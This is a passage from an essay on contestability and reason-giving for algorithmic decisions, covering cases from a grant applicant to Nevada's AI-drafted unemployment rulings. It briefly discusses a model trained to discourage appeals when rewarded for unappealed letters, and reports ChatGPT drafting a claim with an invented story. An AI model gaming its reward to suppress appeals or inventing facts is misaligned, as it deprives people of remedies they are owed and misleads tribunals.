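The baker scored 0.56 and needed 0.60. Her mark for local jobs was 0.4. Suppose the city awards 0.1 for each job an applicant promises, up to ten, and she promised six, but a clerk typed four. Her correct score is:

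S = (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.62

The city owes her the grant. If it sends her a counterfactual explanation, the city may tell her that she would have succeeded with a jobs mark of about 0.53. This accurately describes the city's system, but she will take it as advice to create more jobs. She might promise two more jobs that she cannot afford and apply again next year.

The city would have to add both the value it recorded, 0.4, and the scale, because she can't interpret the number alone. Once she knows that each job is worth 0.1, she can see that the city counted four jobs, while her copy of the form shows six.

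If the city had happened to write that six jobs would have been enough, she would have spotted the mistake immediately. But it could just as truthfully have told her that she needed better accounts. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the same problem with an imaginary mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank refuses her because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She will notice the error only if the bank happens to mention that ratio. Because clerical errors are random, nobody can design an explanation that always mentions the right item.

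Their remedy is for the bank to show Aisha its record and ask her to confirm it. This takes little effort and reveals nothing about the formula. But the institution also has to make clear how it will use the data, which the Australian government failed to do in its Robodebt letters.

### Advice is not evidence

Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the person it affects has information she can use as grounds for demanding that someone revoke it. They contrast this with recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, given on the assumption that this one was right. A person who contests a decision assumes that something went wrong.

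Counterfactuals that give useful advice involve things a person can change, such as her savings, while those that provide evidence of discrimination usually involve things she cannot easily change, such as her race or age. Software that searches for practical advice will leave these characteristics out. An institution may also have to test them in combination, because an employer's system might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With one alternative for each characteristic, checking every combination of n characteristics takes 2ⁿ − 1 tests, or 31 for five characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

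Even the right counterfactual may prove only part of a case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness caused the poor result and that it had little bearing on the work. He had good reports from earlier jobs, but another applicant with the same test result might not.

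Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the system a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a case worker to help them choose. They imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient named Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual link does not apply to him. He may not realise that this matters, but a case worker with medical training probably would.

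They set a fairly low bar for what people need, which is only enough information to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn the decision by the institution's own standards. A bank that lends only when the chance of repayment exceeds 80 per cent accepts that it will refuse some people who would have repaid. A customer can show that the bank was wrong about her by showing either that she would in fact repay or that the facts about her put her chance of repaying above 80 per cent.

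Standard explanations rarely establish either. Suppose a rejected borrower learns that the bank would have accepted someone almost identical. If the two of them deserve the same answer, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but it may be the other one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for explanations that list the influence of each factor, and conclude that such explanations reveal an error "somewhere" near the person's case. They propose three kinds of stronger evidence:

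- The institution has recorded something wrongly, and the correct data would reverse the decision.
- The system left out evidence that would change the result, such as the dated drafts of a student whom a school accuses of cheating.
- Other models, built in the same way and just as accurate, disagree about this person.

The last kind needs care. Suppose a bank could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse a woman a loan and 30 would approve it. If she deserves the loan, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she does not, 30 are. A bank that picks a model at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of getting her case wrong. But that figure includes the chance of lending to her by mistake, so it does not mean that a refusal is 30 per cent likely to be wrong. A split like this is a good reason to have a person look at her file, but a weaker reason to reverse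 the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR, read generously, already entitles people to this evidence. On their reading, the right to give a point of view should cover new facts, and an explanation could be a chance to test the system with other data. They admit that training extra models and reading people's submissions would cost money, but doubt that an organisation should automate a decision if it can't support a challenge to it. Showing people their own data is by far the cheapest of these measures, and it would have been enough for the baker.

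### Grades that made sense only in bulk

The points above concern one person's file. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that when governments use algorithms, the public needs an account of the whole system. In 2020 the United Kingdom cancelled its A-level school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades, based partly on how each school's earlier pupils had done. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

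One of those students might have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she needed a higher rank in her class. She would have concluded that she should have worked harder, although the main problem was how the algorithm treated schools like hers. Pamuk argues that the public could see who was responsible because the government had explained its choices, including its wish to limit grade inflation and keep to the pattern of past years. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. Pamuk thinks the algorithm broke no law, and that an individual legal challenge might therefore have achieved nothing.

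Pamuk calls such an account a system-level justification. Officials would have to defend the purpose of the system, what they designed it to maximise, and its effects on different groups. The American policy known as "Catch and Revoke" shows why this could matter. In March 2025 the State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and news reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in about six weeks. If the department listed the phrases that led it to revoke a student's visa, others would delete similar posts, including lawful political ones. In a system-level justification, officials would instead explain how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they trained the system on, and how many innocent students they were prepared to expel to catch one supporter.

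Publishing technical details does not achieve the same thing. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county released much of its data and invited outside researchers to study the system. The researchers disagreed about whether it was biased. Pamuk complains that officials never defended their choices in a public forum that affected families could easily reach.

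In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) propose giving the justification directly to the people affected. Their example is a system that Austria's employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Their sample sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone. A jobseeker who reads it might challenge the system itself, or might accept a low rating because she agrees with the system's purpose. However, few institutions will want to publish arguments against themselves, and Kolářová and Schmude insist that the people being rated must not be made responsible for checking the system.

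Even a perfect defence of the grant formula would not have restored the baker's two jobs. Unlike her, the A-level students received their grades at the same time, could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and were numerous enough to protest. Justifying the system as a whole suits complaints about the rule or unequal treatment, but a person contesting a wrong or neglected fact still needs information about their own case.

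### When fewer people appeal

Explanations also affect whether people want to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60.

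The average intention to appeal was 5.26 among people given no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. These differences are sizeable for a few paragraphs of text. But the participants had lost nothing, and people who say they would appeal often don't do so.

A general description of how an AI system works reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation did. This is worrying because a general description contains no information about whether the court decided a person's own case correctly. In the study, explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link. A court can write a respectful letter just as easily when its decision is wrong.

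Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, also studied how people react. In their two experiments, people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. These findings are useful to a court that wants people to accept its rulings, but they do not show that people should accept them.

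A fall in appeals is good news if the people who give up are mostly those who would have lost. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and its reviewers catch every mistake that someone appeals. It then starts sending longer letters, with one of two results:

| Letters | Appeals | Appeals by people wrongly refused | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old letters | 300 | 60 | 20% |
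| New letters that help people judge their chances | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| New letters that discourage everyone equally | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Both new letters reduce appeals by 100, but the discouraging letter also leaves 20 more people without something the agency owes them. An agency that counts only appeals could not tell these results apart. It should also look at how many appeals succeed and have someone recheck a random sample of uncontested refusals.

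An agency also loses information when people stop appealing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI for Administrative Justice* (2024) points out that complaints and appeals are data officials could learn from, and that public bodies often repeat the same errors. If the clerk who mistyped the baker's form also mistyped thirty others, the city may not notice until several applicants complain.

### Gaming the rule or obeying it

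Institutions often object that people who know how a system decides will manipulate it. Sometimes this "gaming" is the behavior the rule was meant to encourage. If the baker learns that jobs count and hires two more people, the city gets what it wanted. But if she pays a consultant to fill her environmental plan with phrases that score well, her mark rises even though her ovens burn as much gas as before.

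The difference is whether she changes what the city cares about or only the city's measurement of it. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that good advice to a borrower changes both the bank's decision and the borrower's ability to repay. Gaming changes only the decision. Huang and Grote note that it also favours people with money, who can more easily afford to adjust whatever the system measures.

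Secrecy is a weak defence against the consultant, who may have advised enough applicants to work out the scoring anyway. The city could instead visit bakeries a year later and reclaim the grant from those that ignored their plans. Showing the baker her own recorded data carries little risk of gaming, because she has to prove any correction.

Fraud investigators have a stronger case for secrecy. A benefit claimant needs to know the conditions for the benefit, but an honest claimant doesn't need to know which patterns make the agency inspect a claim. If the agency published those patterns, people who make false claims would avoid them. The agency can reasonably keep them secret if they lead only to an inspection and if an official must then find evidence and disclose it to the claimant before taking anything away. Many parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not get that disclosure.

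Dutch judges have also limited secrecy at the inspection stage. The SyRI system combined government records to identify people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government would not publish the risk model, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to it. In 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

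"Catch and Revoke" falls between these cases. A student who deletes certain phrases to keep her visa has deceived nobody if she never supported terrorism. She has only given up lawful speech, though security officials might say she is gaming the system.

### Letting someone else see the evidence

Courts have developed several compromises between full disclosure and none, mostly in national security cases. One is to give the person a summary that leaves out sources and methods. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered foreign nationals whom Britain had detained as suspected terrorists, largely on secret evidence. The judges thought that a detainee could defend himself if he knew the specific allegation, for example that he had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, since he might have an alibi. General assertions would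 not be enough. By that standard, "our system rated you a high risk" is a poor summary, because it contains no specific allegation that the person could answer.

Another compromise is the special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person in closed hearings. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for certain immigration cases. After reading the secret material, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the person without permission. If a secret source claims that the person met a suspect in Leeds in May, the advocate can question the source's reliability but cannot ask the person where she was that month. The summary and the advocate therefore work best together. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people whose movements the government had restricted on suspicion of terrorism must be told enough about the allegations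 to give their advocates effective instructions.

An institution can also disclose the information only to a court or regulator, as European law now requires when a credit agency claims that its method is a trade secret. A judge can check whether a formula takes marks off foreign owners without showing it to the baker. But the judge does not know how many jobs she promised, so this compromise works far better for disputes about the rule than for disputes about the facts, which she has to see herself.

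In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on software that screens air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Authorities need not reveal the screening criteria when they first deal with a passenger, but she must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. If she does, the court hearing her case must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. She must be able to examine them too, unless that would threaten state security. The Court of Justice also ruled out self-learning systems that change the screening process without human review, partly because their opacity could leave people unable to challenge the results.

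A claim of unequal treatment raises a different difficulty because it depends on other people's data. The baker cannot expect to read her rivals' accounts. The city could show her their results without names, though in a small town she might still guess whose they were. Letting her query the system also carries some risk. Huang and Grote warn that someone who asks enough "what if" questions may be able to copy a company's model or infer facts about the people in its data. Limiting how many questions she can ask reduces that risk, but also her chance of finding the mistake. A regulator that can examine everybody's results is better placed than any applicant to find unequal treatment, if it has the staff to look.

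### Appeals that take ten minutes to write

Language models have made it much easier to contest a decision. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, handled about 30,000 matters in a typical year until 2023, according to Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*. In the year to June 2025 it received a record 44,075. It received another 44,039 claims in the next ten months, to the end of April 2026 (The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’ on Fair Work*).

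Justice Adam Hatcher, the Commission's president, says "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the main cause (iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*). He noticed AI-generated language in many applications, then tried ChatGPT himself. In less than ten minutes it produced an unfair dismissal claim and a witness statement containing what he called "a substantially-invented story", and suggested he could expect between A$15,000 and A$40,000 (Dynamic Business' *AI written Fair Work claims are surging*).

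New employment laws since 2022 have also widened the Commission's powers, which could explain some of the rise. *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent*, by the law firm HFW, considers this explanation but reports Hatcher's observation that the growth came from long-established types of claim. AI is therefore a plausible main cause, though the totals do not show how many of the extra claims deserved to succeed.

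Australia's financial complaints authority also says that long AI-written submissions slow it down because staff must search them for the real issue (The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*). In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office has issued guidance for public bodies on AI-generated requests for information, which often misquote the law (CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*).

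Some of this growth is probably overdue. Very few of the people who lost hours of home care in Arkansas went to Legal Aid, and the others may have had claims just as good. A person who can't afford a lawyer can now get a competent letter for almost nothing. Officials who once assumed that people without lawyers would never appeal now have more reason to decide those people's cases carefully.

That benefit lasts only while somebody reads the appeals properly. Easier drafting has not increased the number of reviewers, so a person with a sound case may have to wait behind many hopeless ones. An overwhelmed tribunal may also review cases less carefully, as the American Board of Immigration Appeals did with its backlog in 2002.

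Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document to disclose this, verify the content and make specific declarations (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). The rules apply to employers as well as workers. They should discourage invented facts and cases, but a truthful claim can comply even if it is much too long.

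If public bodies respond by explaining less, they will probably make the problem worse. If the city sends the baker a bare refusal, she has to guess what went wrong, and an appeal she writes with a language model may attack the formula, the staff and the procedure at length. If the city shows her that it counted four jobs, she can reply in one sentence that the form says six, and a clerk can correct the mistake without an appeal.

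## Who should owe the reasons: the AI system, the institution or a human official?

When the baker writes back that her form promised six jobs, not four, someone has to answer her, whether the software that scored her, the city that bought it, or the official who signed the refusal. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of them owes her reasons. Some think getting the right decision matters more to her than any explanation of it.

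### The city refused her, whatever software it used

The simplest view is that an institution owes the same reasons whatever tools it uses. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, though AI sometimes makes this harder. That includes defending the inference from facts about a person to a conclusion about her. The Dutch tax authority could have listed every fact its risk model used and still had no good argument for treating foreign nationality as a sign of fraud.

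Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, explains why good results would not be enough. By power he means the ability to shape other people's prospects, choices and beliefs without their being able to do the same in return. His argument has four steps:

1. Power over people conflicts with their freedom and equality, so whoever holds it must keep to limits and fair procedures, and must have a right to it.
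2. That right comes from the people subject to the power, who authorise it, usually by democratic means.
3. People cannot enforce limits on power, or properly authorise it, if they cannot tell how its holders use it.
4. Institutions must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the software's part in them, to reasonably competent members of the community.

Lazar imagines a state that pursues only good ends but whose citizens could never find out whether it follows its own rules. He thinks this state would be illegitimate, because people who cannot tell whether they have equal standing do not really have it.

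On this view the city owes an explanation to the whole community, and would still owe it if the baker gave up. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts from the person who lost. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes her argument as an appeal to informed self-advocacy, meaning that people need explanations to work out how to get what they want under a set of rules, and to hold someone to account when the rules go wrong. Vredenburgh's argument requires telling the baker that the city counted four jobs, while the first argument requires telling her neighbours why the formula gives more weight to accounts than to jobs.

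The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure draws on Rawls's idea of public reason to argue that the law should require organisations that automate important decisions to show that they can explain and justify them. Maclure rejects the common objection that human brains are black boxes too, because it compares a machine with one isolated brain, whereas people in institutions reason together. A judge may not know her own motives, but lawyers argue in front of her, colleagues may read her draft, and a higher court can reverse her decision. A fair comparison would therefore be between an institution with the software and the same institution without it.

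Pamuk objects that even explanations meant to empower the public can leave it dependent on officials and AI experts. This is only partly a problem for Lazar's argument, which does not require every citizen to understand the software. A newspaper or a rival expert could examine it on their behalf. The baker would still depend on someone else to understand the software, but not only on the city that refused her.

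A harder objection is that an institution can produce reasons that nobody in it ever had. The city's lawyers could write a good defence of the formula, and a language model could write the baker's letter, without anyone at the city having thought about her application. The institution is still the right party to sue, because it can pay compensation and replace the software, and a junior official cannot. But making the institution responsible does not settle whether a person there has to think about each application.

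### A minister who left the envelopes closed

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that a human official should often owe the reasons. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as using a camera to catch a driver at a red light, or using software to handle a fishing licence if the applicant can appeal to a person reasonably soon. For most other decisions, he wants human officials to work out the reasons in response to the arguments people put to them.

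His main legal support is an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). The minister for Aboriginal affairs, Robert Tickner, had banned the building of a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia because Aboriginal women said the area was sacred to them. Some of their evidence concerned traditions that only women were allowed to know, so Tickner left it sealed and relied on a female adviser who had read it. The developers sued. The statute required the minister to "consider" the submissions, and the Federal Court held that he had not done so.

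Justice Burchett said the minister had to "apply his own mind" to the issues. Staff could help him learn what the documents contained, but he could not simply adopt their view of what the documents were worth. Justice Kiefel thought "a mere summary" was not enough, because a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the material. By the same logic, a minister could not sign a ruling based on a language model's summary of a file he had never read.

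In that case, the rule worked against the women. Tickner had kept the envelopes closed out of respect for them, and the ruling that he should have read their evidence himself ended the ban they had asked for.

It is also limited because the statute gave the decision to the minister personally. Most benefit laws let officials decide, so the duty to consider would fall on them. American law is less helpful to Pasquale. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", but in 1941, in the same dispute, it said that courts should not question an official about how he reached his decision. An American claimant may therefore be entitled to an official's attention but have almost no way to prove that she didn't get it.

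Australian judges have sometimes inferred from how little time a minister spent on a decision that he had not considered it properly. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the minister had more than 700 pages of material and no more than 43 minutes to decide two people's cases. The Federal Court concluded that he could not have considered them properly. Pasquale thinks a minister must personally weigh the arguments that could decide the case, but he does not think the minister must read every page.

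Pasquale also rejects the comparison between a language model and a law clerk. He argues that a clerk has some experience of the world and can grasp what losing would mean to the claimant, while a model only predicts words. This argument is weaker than the one from *Tickner*, which would apply even to a perfect summary. Many clerks have never been poor or disabled, and the woman with the back condition may care more about whether the drafter noticed her June examination.

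A person who has to think about a recommendation also needs to know the reasons for it. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, whose software ranks April, a black woman, last among the applicants. If the software rejects her by itself, there may be nobody she can fairly blame. Putting Herbert in charge solves this problem only if he can find out why she came last. Otherwise he cannot tell whether her ranking is based on relevant information he lacks or on discrimination. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

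### Five minutes in Nevada

Nevada's unemployment office has tried to speed up the kind of reasoning Pasquale wants humans to do. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In 2023 the state began working with Google on a tool to draft those rulings. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool uses the hearing transcript, the evidence and a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals. The referee signs the draft if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, in which case the department looks into the discrepancy.

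Officials told The Nevada Independent that a ruling took three hours on average and that the AI could issue one in five minutes (*Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an official put the time at two minutes for the AI to produce the decision and three to five for the referee to check it.

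The department then announced success before it had launched the tool. *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, 2025), its entry for a technology award, lists decision times up to 75 per cent shorter among the results. Six months later, in March 2026, the department still planned to start using the tool in the coming weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. It had been testing the tool on old appeals. The tool had at times cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some documents, problems the director said his staff had fixed. The contract required nine out of ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers.

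By then the department expected human review to take 10 to 30 minutes. That is much better than three to five, but it changes the savings:

| | Without AI | With AI and review |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | 180 minutes | 15 to 35 minutes |
| Simplest case | 10 minutes | At least 15 minutes |

An average appeal would still take over 80 per cent less time, but the simplest ones would take longer than before unless referees hurried. According to a headline in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, the savings come only "if the review is very cursory".

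Referees would also have to catch the tool's mistakes. If the tool only just met its target, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught 80 of those, 20 people would still get a wrong ruling. We can't tell from the contract's target whether that is better or worse than the referees' own record. But a wrong finding of fact can be hard to undo. Pasquale quotes a warning that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a claimant may be stuck with an error that the AI made and the referee missed.

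In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, Bryan Driscoll, a consultant who advises employers, describes the tool as already in use and doubts that referees will resist it. A referee who keeps rejecting drafts from a $2.6 million system that the director has praised in public will look like a bottleneck. Claimants cannot opt out, and Driscoll found it unclear whether the department would tell them about the tool.

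Human officials were signing documents without reading them long before AI. Driscoll mentions lawsuits over health insurers whose doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denial. The law professor Adam Samaha defends some rubber-stamping as a way for overloaded officials to make decent decisions at a tolerable cost. He doubts that audits of officials' thoughtfulness would work, because thoughtfulness is hard to define and harder to verify, and checking it costs money.

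Pasquale can reply that bad habits are a reason to enforce the duty rather than drop it. A polished draft also makes rubber-stamping easier, and Liu's experiments with Chinese judges suggest that having someone else write the reasons strengthens bias. But a signature is poor evidence that an official thought about the decision. Nevada's referees are better placed than Tickner was, because they hold the hearing themselves and could decide who was telling the truth before they see the draft. If they read the draft first, the state may be paying for a human who adds little more than a signature.

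### The pressure a machine does not feel

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that reasons work mainly by putting social pressure on people, so they doubt that the duty to give reasons can survive if the human is removed. They also question whether a machine's explanation can respect the woman with the back condition as a rational person, since the machine does not acknowledge anything or anyone.

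They support this with the example of jurors, who do not have to give reasons for decisions that can send people to prison. The law can tolerate this, they suggest, because it restrains jurors in other ways, such as making them discuss the case and agree on a verdict. If reasons are meant to restrain human judgment, an explanation from a machine may restrain nothing, though it may still win people's trust. A survey they cite, covering research up to 2017, found growing interest in explanations designed to win trust, while work on explanations that show how a system operates had levelled off or declined.

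The best objection is that reasons are useful to the claimant herself. If a letter tells the baker that the city counted four jobs, she can correct the mistake whether or not it would embarrass the writer. The people who run the system can also feel pressure, since a manager may have to explain to a minister or a newspaper why 500 of the software's decisions were overturned on appeal.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence developers and auditors, but they want evidence of it. Robodebt gives them some reason for doubt, since the Australian department lost case after case and carried on. They would prefer regulators to examine the system and its data directly instead of relying on its explanations. Direct examination would help with a biased formula, but not with the two missing jobs. Their argument is a good reason not to count a machine's explanation as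 a check on the machine, but a weaker reason to stop giving people information about their own cases.

### What if reasons make decisions worse?

Some philosophers would put accuracy first. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque AI system if its results are reliable, which requires both good test scores and expert grounds to think the system measures something relevant. Alex John London points out that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can leave patients undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan adds, much as Bordt and colleagues do, that investigators can test for discrimination without relying on explanations.

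Suppose an agency can choose between a system that explains its decisions but wrongly refuses 80 of every 1,000 claimants, and an opaque one that wrongly refuses 50. Choosing the first for its explanations would harm 30 more of every 1,000 claimants.

Appeals can change which system leaves fewer people wrongly refused. If 40 of the 80 people wrongly refused by the explainable system use their reasons to get the refusal reversed, and only 5 of the opaque system's 50 succeed without reasons, the explainable system leaves 40 people wrongly refused and the opaque one leaves 45. But if only 20 of the 80 succeed, the explainable system leaves 60, which is 15 more than the opaque one. So the case for reasons is weakest where few people appeal.

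Buijsman makes a related reply on the critics' own terms. A high-stakes system usually advises a person, so its accuracy is not the accuracy of the final decision. He cites several experiments:

- People judging whether hotel reviews were fake got 55.5 per cent right alone and 53.9 per cent right with an AI that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.
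- In a study of 181 recruiters, those with an 85 per cent accurate AI chose worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, because they made less effort.
- Management consultants using GPT-4 did 23 per cent worse than unaided colleagues on a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context.

GPT-4 is now far behind the best systems, so the last result is weak evidence of what a consultant could do today. The recruiters' result may stay relevant longer, because it is about how people act when they trust a machine. These studies do not show that explanations solve the problem, and Buijsman acknowledges that standard ones, such as feature attributions and counterfactuals, have done little to improve people's decisions. Explanations designed to make a specific answer easy to check have done better in a few studies.

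He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, the argument from outcomes favours using it. His solution is to let such a system assist an official, as long as the official can explain the final decision without referring to it. In the disability case, software might search the file and point out that a doctor saw the woman again in June. The official would then read the report and give his own reasons. Buijsman advises against systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision itself, and Nevada's tool is one of these.

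A different reply would hold even if the opaque system made fewer mistakes. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about. These duties concern both what decision-makers know and how they act on it, and decision-makers sometimes violate them by using an opaque system. For instance, a parole board that keeps a prisoner in prison because of an unexplained number may not know which facts about him it is acting on. He could complain that the board never properly considered him, even if the number was right.

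They treat this as a strong reason against opaque systems, not an absolute ban, and that seems right. A patient with a dangerous tumour would probably choose the more accurate scan over one that is easier to explain. But she and her doctor want the same result, while the benefits agency and the claimant may not, so the claimant has less reason to take the agency's accuracy figures on trust.

### Could the software owe the reasons itself?

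The law can impose duties on things without feelings, such as companies, which can break contracts and pay fines. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for damage they caused. The Commission never proposed it. A court can seize a company's assets and order its directors to act, but a scoring system usually owns nothing, so its owner would pay the fine. It would also be unclear what still owed the baker reasons for the refusal if the city had since replaced the system.

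Leaving legal status aside, an AI system that owed reasons would need at least three abilities. First, it would have to treat the reasons it gave the baker as binding in later cases, so it would need at least a record of them. Second, it would have to change its decision in response to good objections but not bad ones. An agency could test this by sending it a true correction and an equally confident false one. If the system accepted both, it would be responding to pressure rather than reasons. Third, it would have to retain corrections so that it did not repeat the same mistake with the next applicant.

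An official may write a careful letter because he imagines the shame of a tribunal finding it careless. Developers might get the same care from a model by rewarding careful letters and penalising careless ones in training, even if the model doesn't imagine anything. If the aim is to improve decisions, it doesn't matter much whether the care comes from fear or from training.

Training is a worse substitute in other ways too, because whoever sets the rewards decides what the system learns. If an agency rewards letters that nobody appeals against, it may get a system that is very good at discouraging appeals. Officials are also tempted to discourage appeals, but a successful appeal embarrasses an official directly, while it changes a model only if somebody chooses to train on it. Training also leaves April with nobody to blame. A future system might have all three abilities, and it would then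 make sense to ask it for its reasons, but moving the duty from the institution to the system would still mainly help the institution.

### An AI minister and an AI arbitrator

Governments and arbitration courts have begun to give AI systems official titles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would free government contracts from corruption. The presidential decree behind the announcement made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so there was legally a human who could answer for it. Even with an AI minister, a losing bidder still needed an explanation of why another company's offer was better.

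The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties check that the summaries are accurate, and drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and signs the final award.

The parties may get more explanation this way than the law would require from a human arbitrator. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1960 that arbitrators owe courts no reasons for their awards. English law requires reasons unless the parties agree to do without them, and French law requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be human. Letting the parties check the summary is an improvement, and it would have saved the baker. But two building firms that choose a quick procedure are in a very different position from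 an unemployed person in Nevada who cannot refuse it.

### When the power is private

Lazar's argument applies to anyone with enough power, including companies. He points out that the head of the firm behind COMPAS could tell its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness and so influence decisions about defendants in dozens of jurisdictions. Before such software existed, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts. Search engines and social networks also influence what millions of people read.

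The law mostly starts from the opposite assumption. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that private companies have no general duty to explain themselves. One defence of this is that customers can go elsewhere. If a shop turns someone away without saying why, she can try another. Lazar himself exempts choices that properly belong to one person, such as whom to befriend or give presents to.

People cannot easily go elsewhere when competitors use the same software. Suppose ten employers each have a 50 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If they all rely on one system that gives the same answer every time, the chance is one in two. She then needs an explanation as much as someone facing a government department does, although no single employer has much power over her.

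Applying theories about the state to companies also causes problems. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that the usual philosophical accounts of legitimacy are poorly suited to judging automated decision systems. Lazar's account shows one difficulty, because he thinks power needs authorisation as well as openness, and nobody elected the maker of a hiring system. On that view, the firm could explain every rejection perfectly and still lack the right to make so many.

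A company also has different purposes from a public body. The benefits agency has to show that its refusal serves the aims of a statute, while a lender may only want to make money, so it would be odd to require the lender to justify each refusal as good for the public. But that difference does not justify hiding the grounds. Where a refusal could keep someone out of work, housing or credit, the firm should at least have to tell that person which facts it relied on, how they led to the result, and who can correct them. If the firm cannot get this information from its supplier, it cannot answer for the system it bought.

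## What could enforce a duty to give reasons for AI decisions?

A rejected applicant may have a right to know which facts a firm or agency relied on, but still learn nothing because nobody enforces it. Courts normally act only when someone sues. Regulators and auditors can act without a lawsuit, and the people who write purchase contracts and regulations can act before anyone is rejected.

### Reasons written for the hearing

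A court can quash a decision for inadequate reasons only if it stops the agency from improving them before the hearing. A language model can read the claimant's legal arguments and within seconds produce reasons that answer each one. Under *Chenery* and *Ermakov*, judges should distrust such after-the-fact reasons, but a judge can apply those cases only if she knows which reasons existed on the day of the decision.

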